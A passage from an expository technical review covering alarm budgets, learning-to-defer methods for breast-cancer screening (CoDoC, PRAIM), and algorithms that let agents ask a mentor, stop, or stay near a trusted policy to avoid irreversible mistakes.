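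The same reasoning applies to the detector with bell-curve scores. Suppose that a reviewer who receives A alarms recognises each real one with probability 1,000/(1,000 + A), and so recognises half of them when there are 1,000 alarms. For the three thresholds in the table of costs, the reviewer finds about 39, 16 and 5 novel cases. The reviewer finds the fewest with the threshold that flags 98 novel cases, because those cases are mixed with 18,000 false alarms. The best threshold in this model produces about 350 alarms, from which the reviewer finds 42 novel cases.

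This curve is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If attention falls by half only at 10,000 alarms, the best threshold produces about 1,900 alarms and leads to 67 discoveries. A hospital could estimate its own curve by adding known cases to the alarms and counting how many of them staff recognise.

### Tiers, silencing, batches and budgets

Tiered alarms match the response to the strength of the evidence, as Epic suggested in saying that different staff need different thresholds. They work only if the highest tier stays rare. The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied had four levels, from three repeated beeps down to a silent text message, and still sounded 187 times per bed per day. The hospital had changed the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from a silent message to an audible beep. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding that alarm only when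 atrial fibrillation starts or stops.

Silencing periods remove repeated alerts about the same patient. If a patient's score stays above the threshold for eight hours, Epic's model produces 32 alerts, and an eight-hour silence reduces them to one. Wong and colleagues found that silencing cut alerts substantially, but few of the remaining alerts were for patients with sepsis. If the first alert had a harmless cause, silencing could also leave a new, unforeseen problem in the same patient unreported for hours.

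Batching means reviewing alerts together at set times, such as team meetings. It limits interruptions but uses up warning time. At Emory, the median time between the first alert and sepsis was 1.9 hours. If a team met every four hours, an alert would wait two hours on average. Batching suits slower decisions, such as whether to put a patient on a watch list. Over a whole hospital stay, Wong and colleagues found one sepsis case for every four to eight alerts.

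Hospitals can also try to keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried several ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only inserting short runs of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. This also increased false alarms. In breast screening, adding test images with known cancers did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Test images can also only show problems that someone already knows about.

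An alarm budget starts from the number of alarms staff can review. If they can handle 1,000 per 100,000 cases, the designer sets the false-alarm rate at 1%, which requires only familiar data. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector then flags 73 of the 100 novel cases. The budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. With 1 novel case in 1,000, the 1% rate minimizes total harm if a miss is about 80 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the hospital considers a miss far worse than that, it should hire more reviewers or find a better detector.

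Hospitals should use their alarm budget to set a fixed score threshold rather than a fixed number of alarms. If staff always review the 1,000 highest scores, they will leave at least 4,000 cases unreviewed in an outbreak with 5,000 novel cases. With a fixed threshold, the same outbreak would raise the number of alarms from about 1,070 to about 4,600. Staff could not review them all carefully, but the increase would warn them of a change, such as a new disease or a faulty sensor.

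## Breast-cancer screening: passing scans to a radiologist

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, although most scans show no cancer. Software could do part of this work if it passed the right scans to a radiologist. Learning to defer trains a system to choose, for each case, between its own answer and a particular expert's. Chow's rule, which sets a fixed penalty for refusing to answer, does not account for how accurately the radiologist will read the scan.

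### The ideal rule

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right about one difficult scan, and the radiologist is right on 70% of scans like it, so the system should use the model's answer. On another scan, the model has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist 75%, so the system should defer to the radiologist. Over a hundred scans of each kind, the model alone would make 60 errors, the radiologist alone 55, and a system that chooses between them this way 45.

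Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no rule makes fewer errors on average than passing a scan to the radiologist whenever the radiologist is more likely than the model to be right. If the radiologist's time has a cost, the system expresses that cost in errors and subtracts it from the radiologist's chance of being right before comparing the two.

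Both chances depend only on the model's input. A radiologist may also know the woman's history or have other images, but the rule accounts for this only through the radiologist's average success on cases where the model's input is similar.

### Training with a surrogate loss

The aim is to minimise the number of wrong final answers, whether they come from the network or the radiologist, but a neural network cannot be trained directly on that count. Training changes the network's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and an error count gives no direction because most small changes leave it the same. If a small change moves the score for deferring from 0.30 to 0.31 while the best answer's score stays at 0.47, the network still answers and the count does not change. The count can change only when one score overtakes the other.

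Designers minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, leads to the same decisions as the ideal rule.

Mozannar and Sontag obtained a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more answer. For a mammogram, the network has three scores, for "normal", "cancer" and "defer", and a standard formula converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. If the true answer is y and the expert's answer was m, the loss is

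−log(share of y) − [m = y] × log(share of "defer")

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. A scan that the expert misread therefore rewards only the true answer, while a scan that the expert read correctly also rewards deferring.

Let q be the expert's chance of being right on a given kind of scan. The average loss is lowest when each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share of "defer" is q/(1 + q). Because all the shares have the same denominator, the option most likely to be right has the largest share.

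| | Model 80%, radiologist 70% | Model 60%, radiologist 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's best answer | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Share of its other answer | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Share of "defer" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Decision | Keep | Defer |

Each training scan needs a confirmed diagnosis and the expert's own reading, which makes the data expensive.

### What a limited model can miss

A simpler method trains the classifier alone, trains a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compares the two. With unrestricted models, this also leads to the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it fails when the classifier can only draw a straight line. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and fails to separate the classes in either. With joint training, the classifier can leave the larger group to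 the expert and fit the smaller one, where a straight line is enough.

Their own surrogate can fail in a similar way. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed data on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no errors, but none of the earlier methods found a good pair.

The 2020 formula shows one source of the trouble. If the expert is right, the shares of the true answer and "defer" can add up to at most 1, so the loss can never fall below 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. It reaches that minimum only with an even split, although either decision would be correct. The 2023 replacement is

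−2 × log(share of y + [m = y] × share of "defer")

which falls to zero when the two shares add up to 1 in any proportion. The system can then use its limited flexibility on scans where the choice matters.

Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory holds, no fast algorithm can always find a pair of straight-line rules with an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists. Training on the better loss may therefore not reach its minimum. They give an exact but slower search method for moderately sized problems.

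They could not tell whether their loss also recovers the ideal rule when the model is unrestricted. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that it does, and placed it in a wider family of losses, some of which also allow for the cost of consulting the expert.

### Several experts, and experts who receive advice

With several radiologists, the system needs a separate "defer" option for each. Suppose the model would err on 40% of scans of some kind, one radiologist on 25%, and a more senior one on 15%. If consulting the first radiologist counts as 0.05 errors per scan and consulting the senior one counts as 0.20, the expected totals are 0.40 for the model, 0.30 for the first radiologist and 0.35 for the senior one, so the system should send these scans to the first radiologist.

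Earlier loss functions for deferring to several experts were consistent, but training a limited family of models with them could miss a perfect solution within that family. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) derived losses that avoid this, whether the model and deferral rule are trained together or the rule is added to a finished model. For finished models, the proof covers two experts and extends to more under additional assumptions.

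*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses what information the expert receives, such as a retrieved document or an additional measurement. The system makes both choices before seeing that information.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural loss, which multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of advice, is inconsistent, meaning that minimizing it doesn't always lead to the best choice. In one example, an expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while a rival has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With one common form of the loss, the experts' scores are 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40. The system picks the rival, which has the lower score, because the first expert's score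 includes the high penalty with advice.

Their alternative uses one expert without advice as a reference, since that expert's errors are known for every training case. Suppose the reference errs on 20% of cases, and an expert with advice errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The error rate of the expert with advice is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. On the FEVER and Sensitive data sets, the method had the lowest average loss at every penalty for using advice. The researchers measured this on the same development data they used to pick the reference, so the results may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

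### CoDoC: a deferral rule for finished software

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because regulators require it to stay fixed. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) therefore presents CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer to a clinician without changing the software. It learns from the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis in past cases, and does not use the images.

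For each score the software gives, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician and the software are right, and defers to the clinician where the clinician has the advantage. Suppose 1,000 past scans scored close to 0.4, which the software counts as normal. Ten showed cancer, and the clinician caught six of these but wrongly recalled 80 healthy women. Deferring such scans would catch six more cancers and add 80 false recalls, or about 13 for each cancer caught. The designer sets how many false recalls are acceptable per extra cancer caught, and CoDoC defers these scans if that number is higher than about 13.

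Few past scans contain cancer, so estimates for a narrow range of scores are unreliable. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing helped on a small data set and made almost no difference on large ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of old mammograms. The table gives sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) for a setting chosen to reduce false recalls.

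| Test | Radiologists | Software alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, two readers plus arbitration | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US population new to the software | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| US, software from another developer | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The reported reduction in false positives is 25%, but the specificities in the table give a reduction of about a fifth. The test with the other developer's software included only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than 3 percentage points.

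The statistical tests also treated a shortfall of up to 5 percentage points as no worse. CoDoC with a single reader had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues still describe it as more accurate than double reading.

At the new US site, the software's accuracy fell, but CoDoC still improved on both the software and the radiologists after the researchers retuned its deferral rule on scans from that population. They had 8,783 scans, 139 with cancer, and used half to fit the rule and half to choose among versions. They also report gains after tuning on only 40 cases, which probably means 40 cancers, since 40 ordinary scans would usually include one at most. The study therefore supports moving the method to a new hospital if local labels are available for retuning. The researchers don't report how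 the old rule performed at the new site without retuning.

CoDoC also has no novelty rejection. If an unfamiliar scanner makes a tumour look like healthy tissue and the software scores it 0.01, the rule accepts the answer, because past scans with that score were nearly all normal.

Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to chest X-rays of 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, using software from five manufacturers. It cut false positives for three products but did not improve the two most accurate. They then fitted a far more flexible rule directly to the test answers, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even that rule barely improved on those two products, so no rule based only on their scores could have helped much.

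All of these tests reused old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the team did not run the system in a clinic.

### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women screened in working clinics at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software gave each examination a suspicion score and compared that score with two thresholds.

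- Below the lower threshold, it tagged the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- Above the upper threshold, it waited until a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. A "safety net" alert then marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.
- Between the thresholds, it gave no prediction.

Unlike CoDoC, this rule does not use an estimate of the radiologist's accuracy. The developers set the thresholds on older German scans so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. Radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged normal.

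The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations with the normal tag.

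After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged normal and switched to their usual program for the rest. Before adjustment, detection per 1,000 was 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it. Recall was 44.5 with the software and 38.4 without it, so the software group had more recalls, not fewer. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data by the readers involved and the software's tag. Other methods of adjustment gave similar results, and a simulated placebo showed almost no effect, but a randomised trial would not have needed these adjustments and checks.

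Much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, which raises the question of how many women would be treated unnecessarily.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would have been 16.7% higher than without the software. This calculation includes only cancers that someone found. Those missed by both the software and the radiologists will appear later, and Eisemann and colleagues planned a follow-up of two to three years.

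The sites used machines from five makers. The published subgroups cover age, breast density and screening round but not individual sites or scanners, so a poor result on one machine could go unnoticed in the average. The developer also updated its AI models three times during the study.

### A newer scanner and newer images

The scanner used can affect how many women screening software recommends recalling. In a British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software, which gives an independent second reading and does not defer. It recommended recalling 6.3% of women in 77,840 examinations from an older scanner and 10.9% in 4,692 examinations from a newer model by the same maker.

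They then ran the software silently at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on scans from 2016. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team reset the thresholds on the new scans, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

The software still ranked scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so most of the harm came from the old thresholds. A clinic can detect that problem quickly because it can measure recall rates without waiting for diagnoses. If the ranking had worsened while the recall rate stayed the same, the clinic would have had to wait for confirmed cancers to notice. PRAIM's thresholds could fail in the same way, and a sudden doubling of alerts could also overload hospital staff and lead them to ignore alarms.

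### Whether the radiologist does better

Every deferral rule needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy, and that estimate comes from past answers to familiar cases. Suppose a new scanner produces images that are unfamiliar to both the radiologist and the model. The rule still uses the old accuracy estimates of 75% for the radiologist and 60% for the model, but the radiologist is now right on only 55% of these scans. If the model is still right on more than 55%, the system makes more errors by deferring than it would by using the model's answers. Nobody can detect this until enough diagnoses arrive, and some cancers are found years after a scan.

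Deferring makes the most sense when a scan is new to the model but routine for the radiologist. In the UK test of CoDoC, the model beat the first reader by about 2 percentage points in sensitivity and 1 in specificity. On a US population that was new to it, the model trailed the local radiologists by nearly 2 points on each measure. Those radiologists were reading scans from their usual kind of patient and could also use three-dimensional images.

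In the tuberculosis study, however, all five products did better than the radiologists who read the same X-rays, according to Dvijotham and colleagues, even though none of the products had been trained at the Dhaka centres. A person will therefore not necessarily do better than a product at a site unfamiliar to the product.

Human accuracy can also drift. Mozannar and colleagues model the human as a fixed predictor whose answers do not depend on the system. In one relevant test, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every UK reader whose opinions had not been used to tune it, but those readers worked in the same programme and had never worked with CoDoC. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the normal tag and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. These reading times may change as radiologists come to trust the tag.

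A deferral system also changes which scans the radiologist sees. In PRAIM, about 6 women per 1,000 had a detected cancer. If radiologists had read only the scans without a normal tag, the rate among those scans would have been about 14 per 1,000. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so radiologists might catch more of the cancers, but they might also recall more healthy women. Reading only difficult scans all day may also be more tiring.

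Neither CoDoC nor PRAIM measured how accurate radiologists are when they read only deferred scans. CoDoC's simulations used opinions from radiologists who had read the full mix of scans, and PRAIM's radiologists continued to read every scan. Deferral can also mislead clinicians. In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments after the model deferred. A clinic could measure accuracy on deferred scans by having some radiologists read only those scans for a trial period and comparing them with a second group that reads the full mix.

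### Giving the person a short list

A system that hands a case to a person can also give them a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports a randomised trial in which people answered more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. Conformal sets are longer for harder cases, so people can also use their length to judge how uncertain the model is.

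*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) describes a large online experiment in which people labelled familiar and unfamiliar images with the help of a model's best guess, a fixed number of its best guesses or a conformal set. On easy images, the conformal sets helped no more than the other aids and sometimes helped less. On images unlike the model's training data, they helped more than the other aids, especially when the sets were small.

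The coverage guarantee does not extend to such images, so the benefit probably comes from seeing alternatives when the model's first guess is often wrong. A small set that omits the right answer could instead steer people away from it. The result comes from general image labelling and may not carry over to radiologists.

In screening, the first decision has only two answers, recall or no recall. From a prediction set containing both, the radiologist learns only that the software's prediction is uncertain. Sets could be more useful after a recall, when a doctor has to choose among several possible diagnoses.

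## Agents that stop or ask before a mistake they cannot undo

When a system takes many actions in a row, an early action can affect every later situation, and later good actions cannot make up for some mistakes, such as a car crash. In breast screening, by contrast, a wrong reading of one woman's scan does not change the next woman's scan.

Most algorithms that learn from repeated decisions try all the actions and keep the ones that work. Their guarantees say that the average loss per step shrinks over time, but one fatal error in a million steps hardly changes that average. Three recent methods avoid trial and error by asking a mentor, stopping early, or staying close to a policy that people already trust. (A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation.)

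### The mentor problem

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help at any step. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so 1,000 steps with a payoff of 0.999 each give a 37% chance of survival.

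The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. The goal is that, as runs get longer, both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero.

An agent can meet this standard and still be unsafe if its mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a payoff of 0.99999 at every step has about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent that does equally badly has no regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe.

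### When advice carries over

An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply old advice to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here x is the current situation, x′ is an earlier one, m gives the mentor's action, μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, taking the mentor's action from the earlier situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

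A follow-up paper discusses the assumption using the example of X-ray spots that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. Suppose the mentor leaves spots of up to 3 mm alone and orders a biopsy for larger ones. The agent has learned to leave a 2.9 mm spot alone and treats any spot within 0.2 mm of that size as familiar, so it leaves a 3.05 mm spot alone without asking. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, this adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the risk.

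Suppose that every untreated spot above 3 mm is fatal. The payoff of leaving a spot alone then drops from 1 to 0 at 3 mm, and the run ends the first time the agent needs to ask and doesn't. No value of L satisfies the assumption, because two spots on opposite sides of the cut-off can be arbitrarily close in size.

A better distance measure would place 2.9 mm and 3.05 mm far apart. The agent needs accurate distances, but it does not need to know L or how the measure works. Having accurate distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The kitchen robot has the same problem if its measure gives a small distance between a metal bowl and a plastic one.

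### Why the agent may have to ask constantly

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor shrinks to zero. This means that in the worst case the agent almost never survives, although the mentor always does.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is split into many equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, while the other is safe at the edges and slightly dangerous in the middle. Which action is always safe varies independently between sections, so a question in one section reveals nothing about the others.

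In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and L = 1, each wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it asks none in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving the run is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The worst case must have more sections than the agent has questions, because an agent that asked once in every section would be safe. It can't have too many, because the danger in each section shrinks with its width, and the wrong action would become almost harmless. If the agent asks ever more rarely as runs get longer, some number of sections between these extremes will always make it fail. The theorem shows that no algorithm can rule out such a case, but not how often real tasks resemble it.

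### When asking can become rare

The proof relies on a mentor whose actions follow no simple pattern. If the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited family, it can learn from far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking can both approach zero if the family is learnable in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force. Another is a finite VC dimension, if the situations do not cluster too tightly.

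Their algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and pick one at random according to the weights.
2. Look for the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the action this policy proposes. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and store the answer.
3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. Also ask at a few random steps, and lower the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor.

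The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the harm from each one. If the agent makes 100 mistakes without asking and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.01. The distance test triggers fewer questions over time because new situations increasingly lie close to stored ones.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves the bounds and extends them to tasks in which actions determine later situations. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one measurement, and about 530,000 with ten. Real tasks often involve hundreds of measurements, so the agent would ask at almost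 every step for a very long time.

### Heaven or Hell

The 2025 paper illustrates irreversible actions with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which.

Some earlier definitions of regret judge an agent only on the situations it reaches. An agent in Hell, where all actions are equally bad, therefore has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards.

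The agent can earn less reward than the mentor by reaching worse situations or by acting worse than the mentor would in the situations it reaches. Over a run of T steps, these two losses together are at most T + 1 times the largest total risk that the agent's mistakes can add. If that risk is at most 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000. The average loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer.

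Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for tasks with irreversible actions and infinitely many situations. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation, exact distances, a complete view of each situation and a known family of policies that includes the mentor's.

### Pessimistic agents

Plaut and colleagues cite Cohen and Hutter (2020), who combined asking for help with Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of different models of the world as evidence arrives. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic, meaning it judges each plan by its worst result across the models it still considers plausible.

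Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.6 under every plausible model. An untried action gives 0.9 under models with a total probability of 95% and 0 under the rest. The untried action has the higher average reward, 0.855, but the pessimistic agent chooses the familiar one because its worst result is better. Such an agent would never learn about new actions by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor and learns from what the mentor does. The aim is to avoid causing unprecedented events, including ones the designers did not think to forbid.

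This approach does not need a distance measure, but the agent's set of models must include one that is close to the truth. Plaut and colleagues object that the calculations become intractable in complex environments unless the designer makes strong assumptions. They also note that the approach's guarantee on reward covers the agent's performance only in the situations it reaches, so it does not fully account for the harm from an earlier irreversible mistake.

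### SeqRejectron: stop at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* covers a system that learns by imitating an expert in one environment and then works in another, where the same actions may have different effects. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, applies Rejectron's idea of rival classifiers to whole sequences of actions. It has to meet two requirements:

- **Completeness.** In the training environment, the system rarely stops before the end of the task.
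- **Soundness.** In the new environment, the system's costs before it stops are at most slightly higher than the expert's costs over the same steps.

A system can be perfectly sound by always stopping or perfectly complete by never stopping. For deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, SeqRejectron works as follows.

1. Keep every policy in the chosen family that reproduces all the expert's actions in the training environment, and pick one of them to run.
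2. Use records of the expert in the new environment to choose a small set of the remaining policies as validators.
3. At each step, continue if every validator would take the same action as the running policy. Otherwise stop.

The expert's own policy is one of the possible rivals, just as the true rule is in Rejectron. If the validators stop the system before the running policy first departs from the expert's, the system has taken only actions that the expert would also have taken.

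A small set of validators is enough even though the designer does not know which rival is the expert. Suppose a challenger and 19 validators are drawn independently from the same pool of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees before any of the validators does on a given run is at most 1 in 20. The same ranking argument gives conformal prediction its coverage. A result from game theory then shows that some way of drawing the validators works about as well against every challenger, including the expert.

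### How much data SeqRejectron needs

With n runs from each of the two environments and N policies in the family, the limits on the stopping rate and on the extra cost both shrink roughly as √(log N / n). The extra cost is measured as a share of the highest possible cost of a run. Halving the limits takes about four times as many runs.

With a family of a million policies, a million runs from each environment, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the system stops early in at most 0.8% of training-environment runs and that its extra loss in the new environment is at most 8% of the maximum. By the same calculation, a neural network with a million 32-bit weights would require more than a trillion runs.

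The length of a run does not appear directly in the bound. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the data needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for a 100-step task. The bounds are weaker if policies choose actions at random. In that case, the system adds up the differences between the validators' action probabilities and its own, and stops when the total passes a threshold.

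The records from the new environment need to show only the situations the expert passed through, not the expert's actions. For a self-driving car, these could be dashcam videos from a new city, which show the road but not the steering commands. But somebody must already have driven there competently. No such records exist for a kind of event that nobody has handled before, so the guarantee does not cover the first encounter with it.

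As with Rejectron, the theorem doesn't usefully limit how often the system stops in a very different environment. If no policy in the family matches the expert exactly, the limits increase by roughly the square root of the mismatch. For example, if the best policy departs from the expert in 1% of runs, they increase by about 10 percentage points.

The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The system learned from 30 landings without wind, then had to land in a side wind after a stronger initial push. The researchers chose three validators using 30 unlabelled expert landings from the windy environment. When the system stopped, an expert took over. With a suitable threshold, the system rarely handed over control in calm conditions and did so much more often in the wind. Adding validators made handovers more frequent, but the effect soon levelled off. The theorem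 does not cover this version, which chose its validators by a shortcut.

### Conformal Policy Control: stay close to a trusted policy

A third option is to let the system act differently from before, but only by a limited amount. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with an old policy whose risk is acceptable and a new policy that someone has optimised but not tested. The method mixes them by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action. The probability of action a in situation x becomes proportional to

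min(new(a | x), β × old(a | x))

where β is the cap. A very small β gives back the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

The method chooses β using the old policy's recorded results. It weights each recorded action by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the old one, as in weighted conformal prediction under a known shift. It then adds a worst-case loss for the next, unseen action.

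Suppose the old policy took 1,000 actions. It took action A 800 times with 8 violations of a safety rule, B 190 times with 19 violations, and C 10 times with 5 violations. The new policy strongly prefers C.

| Cap β | Probability of A, B and C | Estimated risk, with the worst-case allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old policy) | 80%, 19%, 1% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 24%, 71%, 5% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 17.8% |
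| None (new policy) | 10%, 30%, 60% | 36.9% |

If the user tolerates a risk of 15%, the method raises β from its lowest value and stops at about 6.6, just before the estimated risk passes 15%. Testing many candidate policies on the old records and picking the least cautious one that looks safe would favour policies whose risk is underestimated by chance on those records. The method's theorem accounts for this selection.

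The theorem limits the average loss to α + max(α, B − α) × s, where α is the tolerated risk, B is the largest possible loss, and s is the average relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the limit is 0.109. In practice, the exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

### Tests of Conformal Policy Control

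Prinster and colleagues tested policy control mainly on two kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and health care use. They defined an artificial safety rule that marked some records as off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions were better than without the limit.

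In the second, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. When the tolerated risk was above 60%, the method gave slightly better results than no control, because the model wasted fewer attempts on unusable sequences.

They also tested a related method that filtered answers to medical questions by removing doubtful claims. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The method did not control a policy in this test.

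In these experiments, a violation wasted an attempt or left a false claim in an answer, and the system carried on. Fatal errors are harder to handle because a small risk per action adds up over a run. The designer would need a far lower α, but the worst-case allowance then requires more records. At α = 0.1%, even keeping the old policy requires 999 recorded actions without a violation, and departing from it requires more.

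### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What the designer must have | What the system does when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor algorithm | A known family of policies that includes the mentor's, accurate distances and a mentor who is always available | Asks, then copies the mentor |
| Pessimistic agent | A set of models that includes a good description of the world, and a mentor | Plans for the worst case or defers |
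| SeqRejectron | Expert runs with actions from the old environment, and runs without actions from the new one | Stops |
| Conformal Policy Control | A trusted policy with recorded results, and the probabilities that the old and new policies give each action | Stays closer to the old policy |

The mentor algorithm can start without any recorded data, but it depends on the mentor throughout. SeqRejectron needs an expert in advance, and another expert to take over if the task must still be finished.

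Conformal Policy Control needs no expert on call, and its assumption about the old policy is easy to check when that policy has been in use for years. However, it assumes the situations do not change, so it offers no protection when an old action becomes dangerous in a new place. It also never takes an action the old policy would never take, even if that action is the only safe one.

### Whether stopping is safe

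In *Learning When to Stop*, a car that has learned to drive on dry, sunny roads pulls over when it drives into a blizzard. Suppose that driving on through the snow has a 0.5% chance of a crash, stopping on the hard shoulder has a 0.1% chance, and stopping in a moving lane has a 2% chance. The car should stop only if it can reach the shoulder. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, but here the penalty depends on where the car stops.

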